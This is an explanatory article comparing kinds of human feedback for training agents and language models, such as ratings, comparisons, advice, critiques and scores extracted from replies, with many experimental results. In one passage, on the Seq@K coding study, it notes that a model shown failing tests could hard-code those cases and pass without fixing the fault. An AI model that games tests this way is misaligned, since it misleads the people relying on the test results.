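The table also leaves out what the trainer has to know. She can see whether the lock has opened just by looking at it, but she can correct a dial only if she knows the right digit. Likewise, if the robot's owner doesn't know a better route, she can't give the information that makes a correction so efficient.

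Showing the agent the answer works best in the lock example partly because the lock has only one correct answer. An agent learning a whole reward function also needs to know how bad the other options are. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) finds that demonstrations narrow down the possible rewards most when the agent gets only a few examples. With unlimited data, comparisons become more informative because they can rank behaviours across the whole range.

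*Critique-GRPO* (2025) applies the transfer eluder dimension to critiques of a language model's reasoning and derives that learning from them can be exponentially more efficient than learning from reward alone. The derivation assumes that critiques are informative about the reward, so it shows how much good critiques could help, but not how often real critiques are good.

The measure can also make an easy problem look impossible. If the trainer always names the best action but says nothing about the others, the rewards of those other actions stay unknown and the dimension can be infinite, even though the agent only has to do as she says. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave finding a better measure as an open problem.

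### Testing the theory on Battleship

HELiX, Xu and colleagues' algorithm, repeats three steps:

- It keeps the hypotheses that fit the feedback so far about as well as the best one does.
- If some action is best under all of them, it takes that action.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts.

In the coin game, tails is at least as good a bet as heads for all three coins, so HELiX would bet on tails without finding out which coin it has. When the best action depends on which of the remaining hypotheses is true, acting on the most promising one either succeeds or produces feedback that counts against it.

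Xu and colleagues prove that HELiX's regret after T steps grows no faster than T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, leaving out a term for the number of distinct hypotheses. The bound on average regret per step therefore shrinks slowly, and halving it takes 16 times as many steps, or four times as many if the verifier's loss is a squared error.

The proof covers an algorithm that can search every hypothesis. For the experiments, Xu and colleagues approximated that search by having a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, propose three hypotheses and the best action under each, then score every action under every hypothesis. In the baseline, the same model proposed one hypothesis and acted on it. Both versions played Battleship, where the agent has 20 shots to sink three hidden ships, and Minesweeper, where it has 20 turns to uncover the safe squares. The game programs, rather than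 a person, supplied the feedback, such as a hit, the type of ship and an updated map.

HELiX collected more reward than the baseline in both games, with a large lead in Minesweeper. It also outperformed a version without the step that checks for agreement among the hypotheses. But it used about four times as many tokens as the baseline, and some of its lead may come from the extra computation. Both agents received the same feedback, so the experiment tests a way of exploring and doesn't compare verbal feedback with a yes or a no.

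### What goes wrong without each assumption

The guarantee assumes that the agent interprets feedback correctly, that the feedback is unbiased, and that the truth is among the hypotheses.

If the agent misreads a remark, it may discard the right hypothesis. For example, the owner may say "not that way" about the speed of a turn, and the robot may conclude that she dislikes the route. HELiX has some protection because it judges each hypothesis on its average fit, so occasional misreadings can cancel out, though regular ones don't. If the verifier's average error is Δ, Xu and colleagues' bound on regret rises by an amount on the order of √Δ at every step, however long the agent learns.

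Language models do make such errors. In one published Battleship transcript, the model notes hits on a five-cell ship at A3, A4 and A5, then suggests the ship might run vertically, which those hits already rule out. Xu and colleagues checked ten games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the candidates at about 96% of steps, which is reassuring for a game with such clear feedback.

In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) test each interpretation of a user's feedback before relying on it, in case it is a misreading. If a user rejects a film with "I wanted something from the 90s", their algorithm, TRACE, treats "made in the 1990s" as a possible requirement. It recommends several films that meet this requirement and adopts the requirement only if no reply contradicts it.

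Words still reduce the number of tests needed because they suggest what to test. The number grows with H, the number of possible requirements, when the agent has no words to go on, and with K / p when it does, where K is the number of real requirements and p is the chance of picking up a missing one from an informative reply. With 1,000 possible requirements, five real ones and p = 0.5, that is 1,000 tests without words and 10 with them, ignoring constants. In a controlled film-recommendation task, TRACE found an acceptable film within 20 recommendations in 73% of cases, compared with 42% for the best prompting method. The agent must still recognise contradictions, so TRACE reduces its dependence on correct interpretation but does not remove it.

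Feedback is unbiased if, on average, the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other. Feedback with random slips can still be unbiased, but consistent politeness makes it biased. Suppose the owner wants the short detour but says "lovely, thank you" whenever the tea arrives dry. The hypothesis that she is happy with any dry route then fits her remarks better than the true one, and more remarks like these strengthen the robot's belief in it. A more capable verifier wouldn't help, because the robot has already understood her words correctly.

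The true hypothesis may also be missing from the set. If every hypothesis concerns the route and the owner is complaining about the angle of the cup, the robot can keep changing its route without ever satisfying her. HELiX wouldn't detect this by itself. It compares each hypothesis with the best one available, so at least one always survives, even when they all fit badly. A robot could check whether even the best hypothesis fits badly and, if so, ask her what she means, but the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

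### How much harm can a misleading remark do?

An agent can limit the damage by using words only to adjust what it learns from simpler feedback. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) describes a system that does this to help a user choose a language model. CUPID shows the user answers from two models and asks which is better. The user can add a remark such as "I need a cheap model", and CUPID then gives a bonus to models that match the remark when deciding what to show next.

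Regret here is the gap in value between the best model and the one CUPID selects. In the simplest case, Nguyen and colleagues show that the regret in one round is at most

max(0, w − κ)

where w is the width of CUPID's uncertainty about the selected model. The margin κ is the best model's bonus minus the largest bonus of any other model. If w is 0.5, a helpful remark with κ = 0.2 lowers the bound to 0.3, and a misleading one with κ = −0.2 raises it to 0.7.

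Nguyen and colleagues describe the harm from misleading language as only additive, which limits the damage in any one round, but the damage can accumulate over many rounds. If the user keeps giving the same bad hint and κ stays at −0.2, the bound allows a loss of 0.2 in every round, even after the comparisons have removed all doubt about how good each model is. To be safe in the long run, the bonus would have to shrink as the number of comparisons grows.

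The researchers also tested CUPID with bad remarks when it had to choose among 37 models, with a program standing in for the user. The goal was to find the model best at mathematics, and the remarks were a request for a model that is bad at maths, the title of their paper, or the alphabet. CUPID's final choices scored about 79 out of 100 on average, compared with 59 and 72 for two methods that used comparisons alone. When the request was for a good maths model, CUPID scored 100, even though it had only the models' general test scores. The bad remarks seem to have lowered its score by about 21 points. But there were only three runs, and the published average combines the hostile request with the two irrelevant remarks, which may have done much less harm.

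## Which kind of feedback teaches better in experiments?

A well-chosen sentence can in theory give an agent far more information than a button press. In practice, the size of this advantage depends on how accurate people's advice is, how long they take to give it, and how the learning algorithm uses it. Some experiments that compare evaluative and directive feedback on the same task used live human trainers. More recent ones mostly replace the trainer with a program or a language model, which makes the experiments larger and easier to repeat but removes people's delays, mistakes and boredom.

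### Twenty students and a car in a valley

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues asked 20 university students to help a simulated car climb out of a valley. The car's engine is too weak to take it straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The best policy is to keep accelerating in whichever direction the car is already moving.

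Ten students gave evaluative feedback, pressing one key to agree with the car's last action and another to disagree. The agent added 1 to its reward for each agreement and subtracted 1 for each disagreement. The other ten gave advice by pressing a key for left or right, and the car took that action on its next step. All the students had about half a second per step to respond and could choose not to. Each student trained the car for one episode and stopped when they thought it had learned or when they got tired of training.

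The advisers responded on more than twice as many steps as the evaluators, and at almost twice the rate after adjusting for episode length. Their input was also almost twice as accurate, judged against the best policy. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the evaluators were probably right only a little over half the time, and an agent can learn nothing from a two-valued label that is right half the time.

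Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay caused most of this. Suppose the car is rolling right, so accelerating right is the only correct action, and an untrained agent picks at random between accelerating left, accelerating right and doing neither. If a student judges every action perfectly but presses one step late, each label goes to the next random choice. The label is accurate only if both choices were correct (1 in 9) or both were wrong (4 in 9), so about 56% of labels are accurate. A late "go right" is usually still good advice, because the car is still rolling right half a second later. The errors fit this explanation, since the advisers' errors clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, while the evaluators' errors had no obvious pattern.

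The experiment was therefore partly a test of timing. Its agent applied each press to the latest action rather than spreading the credit over recent actions as TAMER does, and a slower car would have helped the evaluators most. The briefing also favoured the advisers, because all 20 students heard the solution before they started. This removed the main advantage of evaluative feedback, which is that a person can give it without knowing what the agent should do.

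The samples are very small. The average student gave feedback on only about nine steps. The difference in accuracy is still very unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for some of the other differences is weak. The researchers counted a result as significant if its p-value was no higher than 0.1146, instead of the usual 0.05. That is exactly the p-value of the difference in how well the students thought the agent followed them. The difference in the rate of feedback, with a p-value of 0.11, is also significant only by this looser threshold. Most students in both groups were content with the time they had spent, so there is little evidence here that people enjoy giving advice more.

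The study also doesn't show which agent learned better. For that, Bignold and colleagues rely on Griffith and colleagues' experiments with Advise, which they describe as comparing recommended actions with evaluations. But Advise and the methods it was compared with all learned from right-or-wrong labels, so those experiments can't show whether recommended actions or evaluations teach better.

### Obedience and frustration

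Krening and Feigh did measure learning, in the radiation-leak game. Their 24 participants each trained both the agent that obeyed four words of advice and the agent that applied the Advise rule to praise and criticism. Participants gave praise and criticism in their own words, and a sentiment program trained on film reviews classified each comment as positive or negative.

The advice-taking agent earned more reward and took less time to train. Because people gave both agents about the same number of inputs, it also learned more from each input. On scales from 0 to 10, people rated it more intelligent, less frustrating, quicker to respond, clearer in how it used their input and better at doing the task the way they intended. All five differences were statistically significant.

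Before the human study, the researchers ran the same comparison with a simulated trainer that knew a good action for every square. To criticize, the trainer marked the agent's action positive if it matched the action it would have advised and negative if it didn't. An agent that received these marks on 98% of its steps learned more slowly than one that received advice on 20%. After a negative mark on one of four actions, the agent still has three to choose from, whereas advice tells it which action to take.

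In *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, Feigh and Krening (2018) report what people disliked about giving criticism. One participant "felt powerless to direct future actions", especially when the agent was about to walk into the radiation. Another didn't understand how the agent would use the comments, and a third wanted to give it more complex advice. The agent that took criticism accepted any wording, while the other understood only four words, but this freedom helped little because every comment was reduced to a plus or a minus.

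Some of the frustration probably came from the algorithms. The advice agent obeyed immediately and remembered what it had heard. The Advise agent only adjusted its probabilities, so someone could say "that is a bad idea" and watch it do the same thing again. A second study by Feigh and Krening, also with 24 people, shows how much such details matter. All four agents in it used the same underlying learning algorithm and the same four words of advice:

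- The standard agent followed each word for five steps.
- The single-step agent followed it for one step.
- The unreliable agent decided at random whether to obey.
- The delayed agent waited two seconds before obeying.

People found the standard agent the least frustrating and the delayed agent the most. The standard agent also earned more reward than the delayed and unreliable agents, in less time and with less input. So directive feedback also frustrates people when the agent is slow to act on it. An agent that responded instantly to criticism might therefore have been much more popular than the one in the first study.

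Immediate obedience may matter less in other settings, because people in this game could see the whole board and usually knew the best route. A follow-up, *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), started from the hypothesis that the findings would not hold once the trainer could not see part of the world. This is plausible because an agent that obeys a person who can't see the radiation could walk into it.

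### One reply, a score and a hint

A user can evaluate a language model's last answer and direct its next one in the same message. OpenClaw-RL, the system that Wang and colleagues built to train agents during use, extracts these two signals separately by passing the model's answer and the user's reply to a judge, which is another copy of a language model.

First, the judge gives a score of +1 if the user's reply suggests that the answer worked, for instance because the user says thanks or moves on. It gives −1 if the user asks for a change or another try, or rephrases the request, and 0 if the reply is unrelated or unclear. When the model has used a tool, such as a program that reads files, the judge uses the tool's result instead of a reply, and a successful result usually earns +1.

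The judge then writes a hint of one to three sentences, but only if the reply contains anything that could have improved the answer. For example, "Thanks, looks good" produces a score of +1 and no hint, while "Can you redo this without the numbered list?" produces a score of −1 and a hint such as "write in ordinary sentences, without lists".

The score, r, works like a button press on the whole answer, because every token gets the same advantage. The hint works through a hindsight model, which here is the same model with the hint added to its prompt. SDPO, the method that learned from recorded conversations, compares the two sets of probabilities only for the tokens the model actually wrote. OpenClaw-RL also considers tokens it could have written. At each position it takes the four tokens the model considered most likely and gives each of them, v, the advantage

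A(v) = w(v) × clip[log π(v | prompt, hint) − log π(v | prompt)]

where w(v) is the token's share of the probability among the four. The clip keeps the difference between −1 and 1, because a few extreme values could otherwise dominate the training.

Suppose the model is about to begin its answer and assigns "1." a probability of 0.6, "The" 0.3, and two other tokens the remaining 0.1. With the hint, "1." falls to 0.1 and "The" rises to 0.7. The log differences are −1.79, which the clip cuts to −1, and 0.85. The advantages are therefore −0.6 for "1." and about +0.25 for "The". The hint pushes the model away from the list and towards "The". The score of −1 also makes "1." less likely, but it does the same to every other token in the answer, including the correct arithmetic.

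Each signal has its own loss, and the algorithm adds them. Leaving out the limits on the size of each update, the loss at one position is

L = −r × ρ(written token) − Σ A(v) × ρ(v)

where ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Reducing L makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. The two parts have equal weight. If there is no hint, the second part is zero, and if the score is 0, the first part is.

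Wang and colleagues tested this with users simulated by the language model Qwen3-32B. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed marking, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The users didn't reveal these preferences in their opening message of each session. Training counted as complete when the model's first response suited the user in three sessions in a row. The table gives the average number of sessions this took.

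| Training arrangement | Scores alone | Hints alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three users sharing one small model | 14.1 | 29.7 | 10.3 |
| Three users sharing one larger model | 15.8 | 29.9 | 12.5 |
| Three users with a small model each | 21.1 | 29.4 | 15.0 |
| The teacher's own small model | 18.0 | 17.6 | 14.0 |

Hints contain more information than scores, but training on hints alone usually took longer to improve the model. Wang and colleagues say this is because usable hints are rare. The system updates the model after every 16 examples. If a session has four replies that the judge can score but only one with a usable hint, training on scores alone gives an update every four sessions, while training on hints alone gives one every 16. Tool results add to this difference, because a successful result produces a score but seldom suggests an improvement. A model trained only on hints also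 gets little feedback once its answers improve, since a satisfied user has nothing to correct.

Counting sessions is right for someone who wants the model to adapt quickly, but it doesn't measure how much the model learns from each example. The model could easily learn as much from one hint as from several scores and still need more sessions with hints. For the teacher's own model, hints alone were about as fast as scores alone.

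The benefit of adding hints also depends on how the algorithm handles them, and with poor settings an agent can learn more slowly than it would from scores alone. The judge writes three possible hints, and the system keeps the one that changes the model's most likely tokens the least, which makes training more stable. When the system picked a hint at random instead, the larger model needed 16.1 sessions, slightly more than with scores alone. When the algorithm considered two tokens per position instead of four, the small model needed 20.2 sessions.

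The preferences in this test were simple. The teaching assistant objected to marking shorter than 100 tokens, and the teacher looked for phrases like "well done!". A model can learn such preferences from scores without being told what they are. Two programs that stored notes about each user and added them to later prompts, without training the model, took about 15 sessions. When each user had their own model, training on both signals was no faster.

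### Replies from real users

Simulated users who follow a script are easier to learn from than real ones. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the replies in 109 real conversations by hand and then used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. It found only 36% of the replies they had labelled as feedback. A newer model would probably do better, but any system that extracts scores and hints from ordinary conversation must first recognise which replies contain feedback.

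Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of a complaint is useful beyond the fact that someone complained. They had a stronger model redo answers that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or after reading the original answer and the complaint. Using the complaint's content helped on MTBench, a test of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

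One of their comparisons suggests a reason. An automated judge chose between an answer written after seeing the user's complaint and one written from scratch. It chose the first in 48% of cases when it was shown the complaint, but in 19% when it was shown only the original request. Much of what people add in a second message isn't implied by the first. For example, a user who asks for a chart may then ask for a label on the y-axis. The revised chart suits that user, but a model trained on such revisions may learn to answer requests that nobody has made.

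### When "wrong" is enough

A model's ability to use feedback within a conversation limits what any training method can extract from that feedback. Yen, Yang and colleagues measured this ability in *Seq@K* (2026) without changing the models' parameters. Each model had up to five attempts at a problem and received feedback after every failure. The researchers compared its success rate with that of five independent attempts, which show what a model achieves by luck and repetition.

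In the coding experiment, binary feedback consisted only of a message that the solution had failed hidden tests and a request to revise it. Detailed feedback included up to two of the failed tests, with the expected and actual results. Programs ran the tests, so no person was involved. The table gives the percentage of 40 programming tasks from the HumanEval Pro benchmark that were solved within five attempts.

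| Model | Independent attempts | Told only that it failed | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

Telling Sonnet 4.6 that it had failed raised its score by 26 percentage points here and by 17 points on a second set of tasks. The same message changed the results of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points on either set. Yen and colleagues think Sonnet could work out for itself why its code had failed. Qwen's revised program was identical to its previous attempt 48% of the time.

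The detailed feedback helped every model much more, but it has an unfair advantage because it reveals part of the test, including the correct output. The instructions prohibited writing code for those particular cases, but a model that did so anyway could pass some of the tests without fixing the underlying fault.

Binary feedback hardly helped in CLBench DKR, a set of tasks with long lists of specific requirements. One task asks a model to play a strength coach for women and refuse a request from a man, and the grading list requires the refusal to mention his gender. A model told only that its answer failed is unlikely to guess this. Yen and colleagues tested five models and measured how many of the requirements missed in the first answer were met in the best later attempt.

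| Feedback after a failure | Missed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| None (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| "Failed" | 34.4% |
| Critique from a model without the grading list | 36.8% |
| Critique from a model with the grading list | 73.8% |

Written critiques from a critic that didn't know the requirements helped no more than starting again. With these critiques, Opus 4.7 met 26% of the requirements it had first missed, compared with 37% in independent attempts. When it criticised its own answers using the grading list, it met 77%. The critiques also differed in style, so the comparison isn't perfect, but most of the gain must have come from the list, since the critic was no more capable than the model it was criticising.

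Pass-or-fail verdicts are very useful, even without written comments, if each one is attached to a named requirement. On AdvancedIF, a test of following complicated instructions, seven models solved between 50% and 83% of tasks in five independent attempts. They solved between 93% and 100% when they saw a pass or fail for each item on the grading list.

Even informative feedback often fails to produce a better answer. Yen and colleagues had a language model check 842 revisions against the feedback that prompted them. Of these, 22% satisfied none of the remaining requests and 44% satisfied all of them. Some revisions that did everything the critic asked still failed because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had met.

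### Six signals from an error-free trainer

For robots and games, the broadest comparison comes from Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They trained agents in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. A program that knew the true reward supplied 10,000 items of each kind of feedback:

- a rating from 1 to 10 for a stretch of up to 50 steps
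- a comparison between two such stretches
- a demonstration by an expert agent
- a correction, in which the expert agent replaces a stretch with a better one
- a description, which gives a value to a typical combination of state and action
- a comparison between two such combinations

When the feedback contained no errors, the two descriptive kinds generally produced the best agents, but demonstrations worked best in one environment, a swimming robot. Agents trained on some kinds of feedback did as well as the expert agents in three environments. In others, such as a four-legged walker, agents trained on feedback did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

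The program produced these descriptions, which contain no sentences, by grouping similar moments and giving each group its average reward. Each item attaches an exact number to one kind of moment, whereas a rating covers a whole stretch, rounds the total to one of ten levels and leaves the algorithm to work out which steps deserved it. This supports the idea that feedback on specific features teaches more than feedback on a whole performance. It is weak evidence that people should talk to robots, because nobody can supply 10,000 exact values for combinations of joint angles and speeds.

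Corrections may be more useful than they appear here, because the reward model learns only that the new stretch of movement is better than the old one, as it would from a comparison. It doesn't use the expert's movement as an instruction to follow.

### Minutes, mistakes and knowledge

Metz and colleagues counted items, Wang and colleagues sessions and Yen and colleagues attempts, none of which measures how much of a person's time the feedback would take. With simulated trainers, Schiavi and colleagues' robot needed almost ten times as many good-or-bad labels as directional ones. Directional labels took people about five seconds each. If a good-or-bad label took half a second, the two methods would take about the same time. At two and a half seconds, which is more realistic for someone who has to look at each action first, directional labels would still be about five times as fast. Krening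 and Feigh timed their participants, so their result in favour of advice does hold when feedback is measured by time.

Many simulated trainers never make mistakes, and those that do usually make them at random. Metz and colleagues add errors more realistically by disturbing the reward before generating the feedback, so that mistakes fall mainly on close choices. But these errors still have no consistent direction. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that modelling people as roughly rational and unbiased is too simplistic, and that researchers need better models to design and evaluate agents that learn from human feedback.

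In the valley experiment, the students' delay ruined many of their evaluations but left most of their advice intact. A simulated trainer with one error rate for both kinds of feedback would have missed this difference, the largest between them. The evaluators also agreed with the car's actions 66% of the time on average, and each agreed more often than not. Krening and Feigh doubt that more elaborate simulations can solve the problem, because people differ from one another, and a program may give feedback that no person could and never gets frustrated and gives up.

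Verbal feedback also benefits when the critic knows the answer. In the mathematics experiments with OpenClaw-RL, the judge saw the correct solution before writing its hints, though it was told not to reveal it. In Song and colleagues' test, some of the critiques that did better than a bare "correct" or "incorrect" may have done so partly by giving away the solution. People who ask a chatbot a question often don't know the answer, so they may be able to say that something looks wrong but not what. A fair comparison would give the trainer who writes critiques and the trainer who gives verdicts the same knowledge and the same amount of time. The tests with grading lists equalize knowledge, since the verdict and the informed critique are based on the same list, but they involve no human trainers whose time could be measured.

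| Channel | Speed | Main source of error | Effort for the trainer | Conditions of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys for "agree" and "disagree" | Not measured | Late presses, which left labels right little more than half the time | One press per action, without needing to know the solution | 10 people, fast-moving car, no allowance for delay (Bignold and colleagues) |
| Spoken praise and criticism | Slower than advice, per remark and per minute | The program keeps only the tone | As many remarks as advice, with more frustration | 24 people, small and fully visible board (Krening and Feigh) |
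| Advice naming an action | Faster than criticism | Late advice where the best action changes | The trainer has to know the right action | People who knew the solution, two to four words or keys |
| Score taken from a reply | 14.1 sessions | The judge may misread the reply | None beyond replying | Simulated users with simple preferences, shared model (Wang and colleagues) |
| Hint taken from a reply | 29.7 sessions alone, 10.3 with scores | Few usable hints, and poorly chosen ones add nothing | The reply has to say what to change | Same simulated users |
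| The word "failed" | 17 to 26 points more problems solved by one strong coding model, almost none by two others | The model can't find the fault | One verdict | Automatic tests, no change to the model (Yen and colleagues) |
| Written critique | 74% of missed requirements repaired with the grading list, 37% without | The critic doesn't know the requirements | The critic has to know them and explain the fault | Language models as critics, no change to the model |
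| Values for described features | Generally the best of six kinds | None in this test | Unrealistic for a person at 10,000 items | Error-free simulated trainer (Metz and colleagues) |

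## How should the feedback interface be designed?

People who can only praise or criticise an agent often use that feedback to suggest what it should do next. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal saw this in Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which players teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. Players drag a bar up or down to give a reward, which they can attach to an object such as a bowl. Rewarding an object makes sense as feedback only if the robot has just used it. But Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, reports that 15 of 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, apparently to get the robot to pick it up. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would treat such a hint as a reward for whatever the robot had just done. Players attached fewer rewards to objects as the game went on, perhaps because they noticed that their hints weren't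 working.

### One control for each message

Thomaz and Breazeal then gave players other ways to say what they had been trying to say with rewards. MacQuarrie (2012) summarises the experiments.

The first addition, guidance, let players click on an object to draw the robot's attention to it before it acted. With guidance, the robot needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task. Thomaz also found fewer failed attempts, because the robot spent less time in situations irrelevant to the task.

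Players could also reward the robot instead of something in the kitchen. With this option, their positive and negative feedback was more balanced. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page describes a bias towards praise in the original game, so some of that praise was probably encouragement. An algorithm that can't separate encouragement from approval will reinforce whatever the robot was doing when the trainer encouraged it.

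The last addition let the robot undo a punished action. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that negative feedback is about both the past and what should happen next. A player who punishes the robot for picking up the wrong ingredient probably wants it to put the ingredient back. When the robot reversed the punished action, it learned faster and players felt less ignored. Undoing actions may also reduce the kind of frustration that Krening and Feigh's participants felt when giving criticism.

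These findings all come from one simple game in which most actions were easy to reverse, so they may not apply to tasks where a robot can make mistakes it can't undo, such as spilling tea.

### Two buttons or eleven numbers

A rating can show how good an action was as well as whether it was good, but only if people use the numbers consistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, had 90 online workers judge three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half chose "good" or "bad", and half chose a number from 0 to 10. After judging 100 clips, the workers judged the same 100 again without being told they were repeats. The rows on random answers are simple calculations that assume a person picks every option equally often.

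| | Good or bad | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer both times | 76.3% | 25.2% |
| Answers within one point | – | 58.2% |
| Answers within two points | – | 77.7% |
| Random: same answer | 50% | 9% |
| Random: within two points | – | 40% |
| People whose feedback changed significantly | 15 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Average time for the whole study | 29 min 22 s | 29 min 56 s |

People could repeat their ratings to within about two points, so the difference between a 6 and a 7 is mostly noise. Ratings took hardly any more time to give than the other kind of feedback. Neither kind was significantly better at matching the quantities that TAMER, COACH and policy shaping try to learn.

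The repeated clips also give a rough estimate of consistency, C. If a trainer's mistakes are random, she gives the same label twice with probability

C² + (1 − C)²

An agreement of 76.3% corresponds to a C of about 0.86. The true C is probably lower, because someone who misjudges a clip the same way twice counts as agreeing with herself.

Yu and colleagues then trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's recorded feedback and ran it on the real robot. Possible scores ranged from −50 to 14. Agents trained on raw ratings, with 5 subtracted to make low ones negative, scored about 0.9 points lower on average than agents trained on feedback from the two buttons. Agents trained on ratings filtered with a method called STEADY scored 4.2 points higher than the button-trained agents.

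STEADY sorts each person's ratings into a positive and a negative group. It splits the first 20 ratings at their average, then puts each new one in whichever group keeps the two furthest apart. A 6 can therefore count as praise from a strict trainer and criticism from a generous one. The further a rating is from the other group, the more weight it gets. The better results came from this processing, so a designer who adds a ten-point scale without it may gain nothing.

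A slider between two options asks for a different judgement. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two ways for a robot to serve a drink and asked how strongly they preferred one. Their model of an error-free user is

slider position = (r(P) − r(Q)) / (k × δ)

where r(P) and r(Q) are the values of the two options and δ is the largest difference between any two options. The slider stops at −1 and 1, and k is the share of δ at which this user pushes it all the way. The tea robot's routes are worth 0, 1 and 2, so δ is 2. If k = 1, the owner puts the slider at 0.5 when comparing the short detour with the long one and at 1 when comparing it with the wet floor. A simple choice would produce the same answer both times. If k = 0.5, she pushes the slider to the end in both cases, and it conveys no more than a choice.

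In two studies with 18 and 14 people, ten slider answers predicted a person's later slider answers better than ten choices between "A", "B" and "about equal" did. This test favoured the slider because it used slider answers. People were about equally satisfied with the movements the robot learned from either kind of answer, found choices slightly easier, and did not consider the slider more expressive. Simulations suggest that the better predictions made little difference because choices left little room for improvement. With well-chosen questions, choices alone led to driving behaviour that achieved 97% of the maximum reward.

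People may find it easier still to rate one clip at a time. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that participants found rating less demanding and less frustrating than choosing between pairs. The paper also reports that agents can learn worse with too few or too many rating levels. Since people in the button-pressing study could only repeat their ratings to within two points, a five-point scale would probably convey almost as much as an eleven-point one.

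### Holding the scale still

Of the 90 workers, 74 gave noticeably different average feedback in the two rounds, usually higher in the second, although the robot behaved identically in both.

One remedy is to show the trainer what she has already rated. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, built a screen that shows four earlier attempts and their scores next to each new one. Two are closest to the new attempt in predicted quality, and two have the most similar movements. The trainer can revise the old scores or skip an attempt she finds hard to judge. With this screen, a few people trained a simulated arm to press a button using about 300 scores. The study did not compare this screen with one that left out the earlier attempts, so it shows that the design can work, but not that the examples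 made the scores more consistent.

The algorithm also allows for unsteady scores. It learns from pairs of attempts, and the probability it tries to assign to "the higher-scored attempt is better" depends on the gap between their scores:

target = 1 − ½ × 1 / (gap + 2)²

The target is 0.99 for scores of 7 and 2, and 0.92 for scores of 7 and 6.5. This helped in most tests with a simulated trainer whose scores contained random errors. But 0.92 is far too high for real people whose ratings vary by two points, so a designer should measure that variation before choosing the formula.

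Reference examples suit only some algorithms. They encourage a trainer to judge a long detour the same way this week as she did last week, which TAMER and Advise need. COACH needs her standard to rise as the robot improves, and examples from the robot's first day could keep it from rising.

### When should the robot ask?

A trainer can judge every action, comment when she chooses, or answer only when the agent asks. Judging every action is slow. The workers in the button-pressing study spent almost nine seconds per three-second clip, including the time to read the instructions, so an hour of robot activity would take them about three hours. Letting the trainer choose when to comment takes less effort, but she has to keep watching, and the robot has to infer what her silence means.

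In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and J H (2025) propose that the agent ask for help when it stops making progress. With their method, SPARQ, the agent asks if its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It can ask only a fixed number of questions, with a minimum wait between them.

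They tested it on a simulated arm learning to pick up a cube, with a program supplying the right action whenever the arm asked.

| When the arm asked | Share of question budget used | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 61% |
| At every step | 26.6% | 100% |
| At random | 12.6% | 100% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 13.2% | 100% |

Asking half as often was enough in this test, but asking at random worked as well as asking when progress stalled. Muraleedharan and J H say the task was so simple that almost any moment was a good time to ask. They haven't yet repeated the test with different random starting points. A robot that asks when progress stalls will also keep asking after it has learned everything, because it is no longer improving, unless the designer tells it when to stop.

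The evidence is better for choosing what to ask about. In Erskine and colleagues' diabetes simulation, asking the trainer about uncertain actions worked better than asking at random. However, that trainer was also simulated, and people may not enjoy getting only the hard questions.

More feedback doesn't always produce a better agent. Knox and colleagues' Tetris agent drew extra feedback by playing badly, but ended up worse at the game than an ordinary agent. Liu and colleagues' agent asks for feedback less often over time, starting with five scores every ten attempts and later asking for ten every 100. The trainer can decide when to reduce the rate.

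### What the trainer sees

*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) tested two bar-chart displays on 51 people who trained a Tetris agent over the internet for up to a week. One showed the agent's uncertainty about each move, and the other showed how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. A control group saw only the game.

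| Display | Feedback compared with control | Lines cleared by the final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | – | 927 |
| Performance | 165% more | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 390% more | 645 |

Both displays got people to give significantly more feedback, but the differences in the agents' final performance could easily be due to chance. The group that gave by far the most feedback had the lowest average performance, possibly because of how the researchers measured uncertainty. The uncertainty bar was high when the board looked unlike any on which the agent had received feedback, and any feedback lowered it, whether right or wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that people worked on lowering the bar instead of improving the play. They found that people had spread their feedback over many odd-shaped boards, where it probably taught the agent little.

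Showing uncertainty worked better in Sophie's Kitchen, where the robot looked at the objects it might use next, and looked for longer when it was less sure. Players gave more guidance when the robot had many options and less when it had few. The robot's gaze showed a decision it was about to make, and players had a control that could determine the choice, whereas the Tetris players had a running total and two buttons.

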